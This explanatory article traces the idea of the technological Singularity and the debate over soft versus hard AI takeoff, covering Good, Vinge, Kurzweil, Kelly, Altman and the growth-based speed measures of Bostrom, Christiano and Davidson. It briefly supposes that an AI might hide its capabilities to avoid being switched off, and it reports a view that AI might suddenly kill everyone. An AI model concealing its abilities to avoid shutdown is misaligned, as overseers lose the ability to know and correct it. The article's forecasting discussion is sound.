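# The Singularity and the soft singularity: sudden and gradual versions of accelerating change

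## What do "Singularity", "soft singularity" and "soft takeoff" mean?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted transition in human history after which earlier ways of forecasting the future stop working. Most people who predict it think technology will cause it by producing minds more capable than human ones, which will then drive progress themselves. Some expect the change to be over in days, before anyone can respond. Others expect it to take years or decades, so that people can follow it as it happens and often change along with their machines. This gradual change is called a soft singularity. The related terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" describe how long the transition takes, which writers on AI now usually measure from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.

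AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, says that "singularity" has shifting meanings and that researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer use the word much. Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, uses it for something far smaller, which according to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* is roughly the disruption that follows when a new technology, such as digital photography, becomes more useful than an old one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had drawn new attention to the term in its larger sense, once found mostly in science fiction.

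### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in print in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as the two men knew them could not continue. Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation contains no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, noticed the absence of thinking machines when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly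 absorb.

The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

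Much of the force of this argument comes from the definition. A machine that outperforms everyone at everything must also outperform them at designing machines. But the definition does not determine how fast the machines would improve. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and then capability could keep rising too slowly to count as an explosion. Good gave no rate. He did judge it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. That error counts against his forecast of when the first machine would arrive, but not against his conditional claim about what such a machine could do.

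Vinge presented his own version at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts had been promising such things for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge also described four ways the event might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might link people and computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

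Vinge argued from evolution that forecasts would fail after that point. Animals can adapt to a problem, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Speed is only part of the difference, though. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running faster, and he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he thought that reflecting on it offered the best available guesses about what comes afterwards.

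In 1993, Vinge described a mostly sudden Singularity. He wrote that it would probably arrive faster than any technical revolution so far, that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". Yet the same essay devotes many pages to a gentler route, which he called intelligence amplification: better interfaces, teams of people and computers, and the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this was a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI, and observed that most of the people building it did not recognise it as such. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most experts assumed, the hardware of 1992 may have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, performance curves would flatten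 in the early 2000s and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

Broderick (2012), himself a science-fiction writer, complains that scholars often deny Vinge the credit he deserves for the idea by citing von Neumann and Good instead. He is also delighted to find that Robert Heinlein sketched the same curve in fiction some sixty years earlier.

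### Three predictions under one name

By 2007 the word "Singularity" covered enough different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted them into schools. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The school of accelerating change, associated with Ray Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lives. Because technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, they expect too little. In its strong form, the school also claims that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so that anyone can extend the curves to date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision.

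Vinge's event horizon school argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so the future will differ in kind from the past once something smarter takes part. In its strong form, the school claims that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, which makes the future after superhuman intelligence absolutely unpredictable. For example, a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

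The intelligence explosion school goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a threshold borrowed from nuclear physics. If *k* is that average, one initial improvement leads to *k* improvements in the next round, *k*² in the one after, and *k*ⁿ after *n* rounds. With *k* = 0.9, the series dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, improvements including the first. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117, and the numbers keep rising until physical limits intervene. This arithmetic leaves out how long a round lasts. Fifty rounds would take about two days if each lasted an hour, but half a century if each lasted a year.

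Yudkowsky observed that although the schools' core claims support one another, their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both of the other schools. On the event horizon view, such a description is impossible. On the intelligence explosion view, minds that run on transistors would push progress well above the trend that human engineers had set.

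One of these predictions can therefore come true while another fails. Computing could go on doubling for decades without any machine surpassing people, which would support the accelerating-change school but not the other two. The self-improvement loop could also close and produce minds whose behaviour remains partly predictable. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win, which is enough to refute the strong event-horizon claim but not its core. Evidence for "the Singularity" is therefore always evidence for a particular version of it. Which version people mean also depends on who is discussing it. LessWrong, a discussion site on which Yudkowsky's ideas are prominent, concentrates on the intelligence explosion, as did the philosopher David Chalmers in his analysis.

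Yudkowsky objected to definitions of the Singularity that carry no argument. An old FAQ by the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky asked what would make that moment interesting apart from the definition. He named Vinge's event horizon as the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word. It is fair to credit Vinge with the meaning, but according to Ulam, von Neumann had used the word earlier.

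### Soft and hard takeoff

None of the three core claims specifies how long the transition lasts. Vinge (2005) addressed that question in a talk for the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005. In a soft takeoff, he said, the complete transition takes years, and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and comes without obvious precursors.

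Vinge listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* under the soft heading. He listed only one work under the hard heading, Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", first published in 1983. The imbalance is little evidence of which outcome he thought likely, since his slides also give reasons for granting the hard scenario "plausibility -- even likelihood". But he hoped for the soft one, which he considered much safer.

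The hard definition's hundred hours is a little over four days, and the soft definition begins at years, so a transition of six months fits neither. The hard definition also requires both brevity and lack of warning, but a change might take four days after everyone had expected it for a decade. Later authors have tried to fix these problems with numbers and have added more pairs of terms, such as fast and slow or continuous and discontinuous. AISafety.info cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who predicts a "slow takeoff" but still considers an intelligence explosion very likely, because he expects continuous growth that eventually becomes extremely fast. Conversely, a hard takeoff does not require machines that redesign themselves, since ordinary human research might produce a large enough jump.

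The term has also narrowed since 2005. Vinge applied it to the speed of passage through the Singularity by any route, including brain interfaces and networks, while more recent writers usually mean AI alone. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, arranges the future as nested questions. He first asks whether people can build a superintelligent machine and whether they will, and then whether the takeoff will be hard or soft. For the soft branch only, he also asks whether a global hegemon will emerge.

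In his slides, Vinge describes a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, which doesn't require anything to be infinite. The graph of the absolute value of *x*, for example, has a corner at zero, where its slope switches from −1 to +1, but all its values are finite. "Soft singularity" will still sound like a contradiction to some readers, because the best-known singularities in mathematics are points where a quantity becomes infinite. From physics, Vinge took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and beyond which things are "intrinsically less knowable". This is much weaker than the absolute unpredictability in Yudkowsky's strong claim, and it is compatible with a transition that takes thirty years.

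*The Singularity Is Near* shows why Vinge could classify Kurzweil's singularity as soft. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will remain mathematically finite but will be so steep that they seem to rupture history to biological humans who have not enhanced themselves. He expects everyone else to have merged with the technology by then, so whether the transition feels soft would depend on whether a person has merged. According to Fortune's summary, he expects human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, which leaves sixteen years for the transition.

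### Kelly's soft singularity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used "soft singularity" in his own sense in *The Inevitable* (2016). The book describes twelve technological forces that Kelly expects to shape the next thirty years, including sharing, tracking, filtering and the spread of cheap AI into everything. The phrase appears in the last chapter, "Beginning", where, according to SuperSummary's *The Inevitable*, the forces intensify together until humans and machines depend on each other in complex ways, on scales that no individual can perceive.

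Kelly calls what emerges from this convergence the holos. Ogilvy (2017), in *The Future According to Kevin Kelly*, gives the definition as the collective intelligence of all humans, the collective behaviour of all machines, the intelligence of nature, and whatever behaviour arises from the whole. In this account, no superintelligence takes over. *Resistance is Futile* (2017), a review also published in *IEEE Micro*, reports that Kelly rejects the idea of a singularity in which AI grows exponentially and makes humans irrelevant. He expects a symbiosis and compares its arrival to ice turning into water.

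Kelly's soft singularity still contains a break. In his comparison, ice warms gradually and then changes its character at a certain temperature. He also writes that humanity stands "right at the cusp of that discontinuity", at the start of a process that will last about a century. His singularity is soft because the change takes a long time, people play a working part in it, and nobody is in charge at the end.

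Kelly was already developing the idea in *Technium Unbound*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation (Kelly, 2014), which described humanity as living inside a superorganism that it made and now depends on for its life. To illustrate the scale, he counted a quintillion transistors in the talk and a sextillion, a thousand times as many, in the book two years later. Such a large difference suggests that he uses these figures more to impress readers than to give an accurate count.

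Reviewers doubted that the holos would form a unified whole more than they doubted its parts. Ogilvy accepts that regions of technology are highly interconnected and have momentum, but connected things do not always merge. He compares the holos to Hegel's world spirit, which Hegel believed had reached full self-consciousness in the age of Napoleon. In Ogilvy's account, it then shattered into world wars and culture clashes. Foresight International's more hostile review, *The Inevitable*, likens the book to sacred literature from inside the Silicon Valley bubble and objects to its assumption that the whole world will be brought into the network.

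Although Kelly rejects runaway AI, he shares with Vinge the idea of a network that becomes intelligent together with its users. In 1993 Vinge listed this as one of four routes to the Singularity, and he thought the internet might bring it about before anything else did. Vinge expects that the network may wake up as something superhuman, while Kelly does not think "superhuman" is a meaningful description of a mind.

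Kelly set out his reasons in an essay of April 2017. Intelligence, he argues, cannot be ranked on a single scale because it consists of many abilities, which species combine differently. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is less capable in other ways. Minds also face trade-offs, like all engineered things, so a machine that does everything will perform worse at each task than a machine specialised for it. Kelly (2017) sees no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, since every physical quantity known to science, including temperature and speed, is finite. He also argues that thinking alone does not produce knowledge of the world. Experiments are needed too, and those on living cells take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter. He therefore expects a Cambrian explosion, in which many new kinds of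 mind appear, rather than a nuclear explosion of intelligence. He expects these minds to be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily superior to it.

Kelly seems right that intelligence has many dimensions, but that does not rule out a machine that beats people on every dimension they care about. Only his trade-off argument counts against such a machine, and trade-offs apply at a given level of resources. A large modern computer beats an old one at every task because it has more of every resource. His argument about limits is weaker still. He asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, which is a fair question but not evidence that they are. His strongest argument, the one about experiments, supports a slow transition but does not show that superhuman minds are impossible.

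The essay also recounts an exchange with Kurzweil. In 2017 Kelly could find no evidence that the intelligence of AI systems, rather than the resources put into them, was growing exponentially, and he asked Kurzweil for some. Kurzweil replied that intelligence rises by levels and that each new level requires exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential growth in the inputs adds levels at a linear rate. Vinge's slides from 2005 had proposed a similar relation, half in jest, as a law by which the Singularity might fail to happen. It said that the maximum effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware power, so if hardware power doubles every two years, that maximum rises by a fixed amount every two years. The three men interpreted nearly the same relation differently. Vinge saw a way for the Singularity to fail, and Kelly saw almost the opposite of an explosion.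 Kurzweil was content because, by his count, only a few levels remained and his date of 2029 still looked comfortable.

### Altman's gentle singularity

On 10 June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on his personal blog. The title sounds much like Kelly's phrase, and the essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Altman writes that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far the experience is much less weird than one would expect. The commentary *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* says his forecast rests on several feedback loops that run at once. AI speeds up research, the research yields better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. The commentary adds that the essay was meant to persuade as well as inform, and that its title presents the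 impact as big but manageable, even mundane.

In Yudkowsky's list, "event horizon" is the term for Vinge's school and means the point where prediction breaks down. Altman uses it differently. He says that the world has already passed the event horizon, finds it still recognisable, and goes on to make predictions. His use is nearer to the one in physics, where a traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon but can no longer turn back. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which would move Altman into Good's school, and noted that people on social media hotly debated the claim.

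The word "gentle" drew a separate objection from Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when, in Mowshowitz's view, by default it would not be. Vinge's definition of "soft" refers to how long the takeoff lasts, while "gentle" also suggests that the change will not hurt, and a takeoff of twenty years could still end badly.

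Vinge, Kurzweil, Kelly and Altman all describe a change that people are aware of as they live through it, but they disagree about what it leads to. Vinge applies "soft" to the takeoff, meaning that the change is slow but still produces minds that surpass present-day humans, as a hard takeoff would. Kurzweil expects those minds to be people who have merged with their machines, and Altman expects superintelligence built by companies such as his own. Kelly applies "soft" to the singularity itself, because he doubts that such minds will ever exist.

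Slow change would therefore be consistent with either Vinge's soft takeoff or Kelly's soft singularity. If AI improved steadily for twenty years and one system then outdid people at every intellectual task, Vinge's soft takeoff would have happened and Kelly would have been wrong. Kelly's soft singularity would have happened if AI instead branched into thousands of specialised kinds, all entangled with human life and none better than people at everything. Unless the network as a whole had become superhumanly intelligent, this would not be a Singularity by Vinge's 1993 standard, and the world would have more technology than he thought it could ever absorb.

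## How are speed and smoothness measured?

Vinge measured a takeoff by how long it lasts, giving the hard version a hundred hours. Many later writers also measure duration, although they disagree about when a takeoff starts and ends. Others measure how fast the world economy grows. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, began collecting the rival definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). When he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff to define the terms, they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

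### Clock time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed widely used cut-offs for takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, he measures the real-world time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* lists his three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The length of a takeoff limits how people can respond, since a parliament has time to pass laws during a slow takeoff but not during one that lasts an afternoon.

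On LessWrong's reference page on takeoff, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard one lasts minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

The end points are harder to define than the cut-offs. Machines beat people at arithmetic and chess long before they could hold a conversation, so "human-level AI" has no obvious date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that both ends of the interval are "very slippery". She thinks it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence must be without naming real-world feats it should achieve. She also suspects that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the mental work people do) within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind. They therefore count the takeoff from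 an earlier point, which makes it look longer than it would by a stricter standard.

### Milestones

Forecasters can make the end points more precise by defining them by the tasks an AI can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has five milestones. An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. A superhuman AI researcher can automate all AI research and development, which also requires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. A superintelligent AI researcher outperforms the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person outperforms the median one. A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the ability to automate all white-collar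 work. Artificial superintelligence outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

Takeoff speed is then measured by the time between two chosen milestones. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

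These definitions leave room for judgement. If the median researcher scores 100 on some scale of ability and the best scores 130, a superintelligent AI researcher has to score 190. But there is no agreed scale of research ability, and a different scale would move the milestone. The AI Futures Project also warns that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for the general milestones are less certain than those for automated research.

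Forecasters who expect the same events can still report different takeoff lengths if they start counting from different milestones. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts takeoff from the superhuman AI researcher in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), whereas Lifland's figures start from the automated coder. If the automated coder arrives in January 2030, the superhuman researcher in January 2031 and superintelligence in July 2031, takeoff lasts eighteen months by Lifland's count and six by METR's.

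Tom Davidson, who builds economic models of AI progress, published two sets of estimates that differ because they count different tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Counting tasks across the world economy, he gave a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than three years and an 80% chance of one shorter than ten. Counting only tasks in AI research and development, he gave 30% and 70%. He called these probabilities "not robust". The second set is lower because he expects AI research to be among the first work that AI takes over. On his view, by the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it will be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress will already have sped up.

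### The date when takeoff starts

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins. Forecasters use "timelines" to mean the wait until some milestone, and Zvi Mowshowitz discusses them in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) under the heading "Time Until What?" In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, which changed the expected start of takeoff as METR counts it. Such a change does not by itself alter how long the later stages will take.

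A takeoff can start early and still be slow. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time after that to transform the physical world. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case for preferring an early start and a slow takeoff, a position it associates with Altman. The start date and speed of takeoff may still be correlated. Cotra thinks that someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later start, because the obstacles that slow progress after science is fully automated would also slow it before then.

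### World output

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposes a test that anyone could check against economic statistics. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. He treats output as an indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones.

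Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8% a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore still includes years of unprecedented growth.

Suppose world output grows at 3% a year at first and the growth rate doubles every two years, reaching 6% in year 2, 12% in year 4 and 24% in year 6. With continuous compounding, output doubles over any period in which the area under the growth-rate curve is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The first four-year doubling runs from about year 2.8 to year 6.8, and the first one-year doubling begins around year 8.5. The four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow under this test.

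If the growth rate instead starts at the same 3% but doubles every six months, it reaches 12% after one year and 48% after two. The first four-year doubling starts about a year and a half before year 0 and ends near year 2.5. This takeoff is fast because the first one-year doubling begins before then, near year 1.7. Yet output follows a smooth curve in both cases, with no jumps.

For growth of this kind, whether a takeoff is fast or slow depends only on how quickly the growth rate rises, not on its starting value. If *x* is the factor by which the rate rises each year, the borderline case satisfies *x*⁴ = *x*³ + *x*² + *x* + 1, which gives *x* ≈ 1.93. The takeoff is therefore fast if the growth rate doubles in less than about 1.06 years and slow if it takes longer.

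Christiano's two comparisons can give different answers. In the economy whose growth rate doubles every two years, the first two-year doubling begins at about year 6.0, roughly two months before the first eight-year doubling ends. That economy therefore narrowly fails the test with eight years and two years, although it passes the one with four years and one year.

Applying Bostrom's classes to these curves requires capability milestones, because growth rates alone do not show when AI reaches human level. Suppose AI reaches human level at year 0 in both economies, and superintelligence arrives at the end of the first one-year doubling. The takeoffs then last about 9.5 years and 2.7 years. Bostrom would call both moderate, while Christiano would call the longer one slow and the shorter one fast, so two forecasters could agree on a curve and still disagree about whether it shows a slow takeoff.

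Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, tested whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have a historical precedent. Working for the research group AI Impacts, he took estimates of gross world product and looked for periods when output doubled in *n* years without having doubled earlier in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less.

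By this test the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, since slower doublings led up to it. The two exceptions are weaker evidence, because estimates of prehistoric output are sparse reconstructions, and Kokotajlo himself calls the earlier case less clear. At most they suggest that a fast takeoff has happened before, on a scale of millennia.

### What output figures miss

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides by Davidson, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. Output measures impact, which can lag far behind capability or arrive suddenly after capability has risen steadily for a long time.

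*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI can improve gradually for years while its share is too small to noticeably affect total output, then dominate the total within a short time. A reply to the post checks this with arithmetic. Let human output equal 1, and let AI substitute perfectly for human work, so that total output is 1 plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, which almost doubled the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

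If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. AI has added only about 12% to the total in the preceding four years, far short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, and in this model the takeoff is fast if that rate is above roughly threefold a year and slow if it is below. The AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year at the end of 2025, which is above that threshold. However, revenue is a poor proxy for output, and the project notes that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

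Laws can also keep a capability from showing up in the statistics. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) describes Yudkowsky's view that governments may keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works. An AI system might also hide what it can do if it expected people to switch it off once they knew. In either case, growth figures would look ordinary while capability rose.

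In a written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He is willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling of output, and on that reading he is confident that no four-year doubling will precede it. The two can therefore state their disagreement in terms of Christiano's test. But if Yudkowsky is right, the test would give economists no warning, and nobody would be alive to apply it afterwards.

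Even without secrecy or regulation, a very large difference in technology can make little difference to measured output, because the goods that AI cannot make cheaper come to dominate spending. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods whose prices do not change, and they keep buying the two in the same proportions. A basket that cost 100 now costs 55, so the same money buys 82% more. If AI had made the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost just over 50, and the same money would buy about 100% more.

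Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the human pace of the past two decades, these fields would make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology changes little, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to keep it from stagnating.

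Her measure helps show how much of a technological advantage a lead in AI would give. At fifty years of progress per calendar year, a country six months ahead of its rivals would have technology 25 years more advanced. At two years of progress per calendar year, the same lead would put its technology one year ahead.

### Continuous and slow

Smoothness needs its own measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has risen by 2 points a year and a new system scores 20 points above the trend, the jump equals ten years of progress. The researchers have to judge how to extend the trend, because a straight line fitted to exponential progress would make later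 advances look like jumps.

Whether change looks sudden or gradual also depends on the choice of score. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers report a modest gain on some benchmark in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The underlying growth is regular, but almost everything people care about happens in one year. Yudkowsky gives the physical example of the first nuclear pile in Chicago, which was already almost critical an hour before it went critical. He concludes that one can always find some quantity that changed continuously, but that this offers little protection against sudden effects.

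A process can be smooth by every measure and still be fast. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. If the system does this work itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. With a tenth of the recalcitrance, intelligence follows the same curve ten times as fast and just as smoothly. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, describe a company whose AI can fully replace its employees, which would let it multiply its workforce by a hundred thousand. They think those AI workers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

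Whether a change looks continuous also depends on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a graph of the last ten thousand years, although world output may have followed a single accelerating trend. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast".

Christiano's "slow" is largely about whether intermediate stages come first, so some readers want to drop the word. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, he argues that a smooth takeoff could well be faster than a sharp one, because useful AI would be available earlier to speed up further work. He proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. He would also accept "soft" and "hard", but that pair doesn't quite solve his problem, because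 Vinge had already defined it by duration.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts the paradox more strongly: the "slow" curve is higher than the fast one at every point. This holds when both curves reach superintelligence on the same date. If that date is 2040, a gradual takeoff might begin to transform the economy in 2030, while in the sudden case little would happen until 2039, so the gradual world would have the more capable AI throughout the 2030s. Yudkowsky objects that the two sides do not agree on a fixed date for superintelligence. If both takeoffs instead began in 2030, the sudden one might be over in 2031 and the gradual one in 2040, and the "slow" curve would be lower for most of the decade.

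## Does accelerating growth reach infinity on a date?

Many predictions of the Singularity name a year, and one famous curve becomes infinite on a particular Friday. Forecasters get these dates by fitting a curve to historical data and extending it. Whether the curve reaches infinity on a date depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity gets larger.

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and at first grows by 3 a year. Under linear growth, it keeps adding 3 a year. Under exponential growth, it keeps adding 3% of its current size each year, so it doubles every 23 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with size. In the simplest case, the quantity grows at 6% a year when it reaches 200 and at 12% when it reaches 400. Under S-shaped, or logistic, growth, the percentage falls towards zero as the quantity nears a ceiling, here 1,000.

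| Kind of growth | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 130 | 190 | 400 |
| Exponential | 135 | 246 | 2,009 |
| Hyperbolic | 143 | 1,000 | no value (infinite at year 33.3) |
| S-shaped | 134 | 232 | 757 |

After ten years the four values lie within 10% of one another, and after thirty the S-curve is still only 6% below the exponential. Historical estimates often have larger errors than that, so they can fit several of these curves until quite late in the process.

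### Where the date comes from

One equation covers the first three kinds of growth: d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*^(1+*e*). The left side is the amount *x* gains per year, *k* is a positive constant, and *e* (not the base of natural logarithms) sets how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate, *k*·*x*^*e*. When *e* = −1, growth is linear. When *e* = 0, the growth rate is *k* at every size, so growth is exponential and *x* is finite on every date.

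If *e* is above zero, the growth is hyperbolic. We can find the date from *y* = *x*^(−*e*), which falls to zero as *x* rises to infinity. By the chain rule, *y* changes at the rate −*e*·*x*^(−*e*−1)·d*x*/d*t*. Substituting the growth equation for d*x*/d*t* cancels every *x* and leaves the constant −*e*·*k*. So *y* falls in a straight line and reaches zero after a finite time *T*, when *x* becomes infinite. *T* equals 1 divided by the product of *e* and the starting growth rate.

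For a quantity that starts at 3% a year, *T* is 33 years if *e* = 1, 333 years if *e* = 0.1 and 3,333 years if *e* = 0.01. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive power, however small, is enough for the quantity to reach infinity in a finite time. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time because each one takes the same share of the time left. With *e* = 1 that share is half, so the doublings take 16.7 years, 8.3 years, 4.2 years and so on, which add up to 33.3 years.

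No physical quantity can keep to this schedule. Some step in the real process, such as a pregnancy or the construction of a factory, takes a minimum time, and the curve eventually requires doublings faster than that. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, shows the effect of such a delay with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is the square of the inputs. If each input grows by the amount of the output, the inputs go from 1 to 2, 6 and 42 over three generations, and output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. The numbers grow quickly but always stay finite. If the same economy reinvests continuously, each input *x* follows d*x*/d*t* = *x*² and reaches infinity at the end of the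 first generation.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known forecast of this kind in *Science*. In most species, crowding slows population growth. The three researchers suggested that humans might be different because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at improving its living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population size, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

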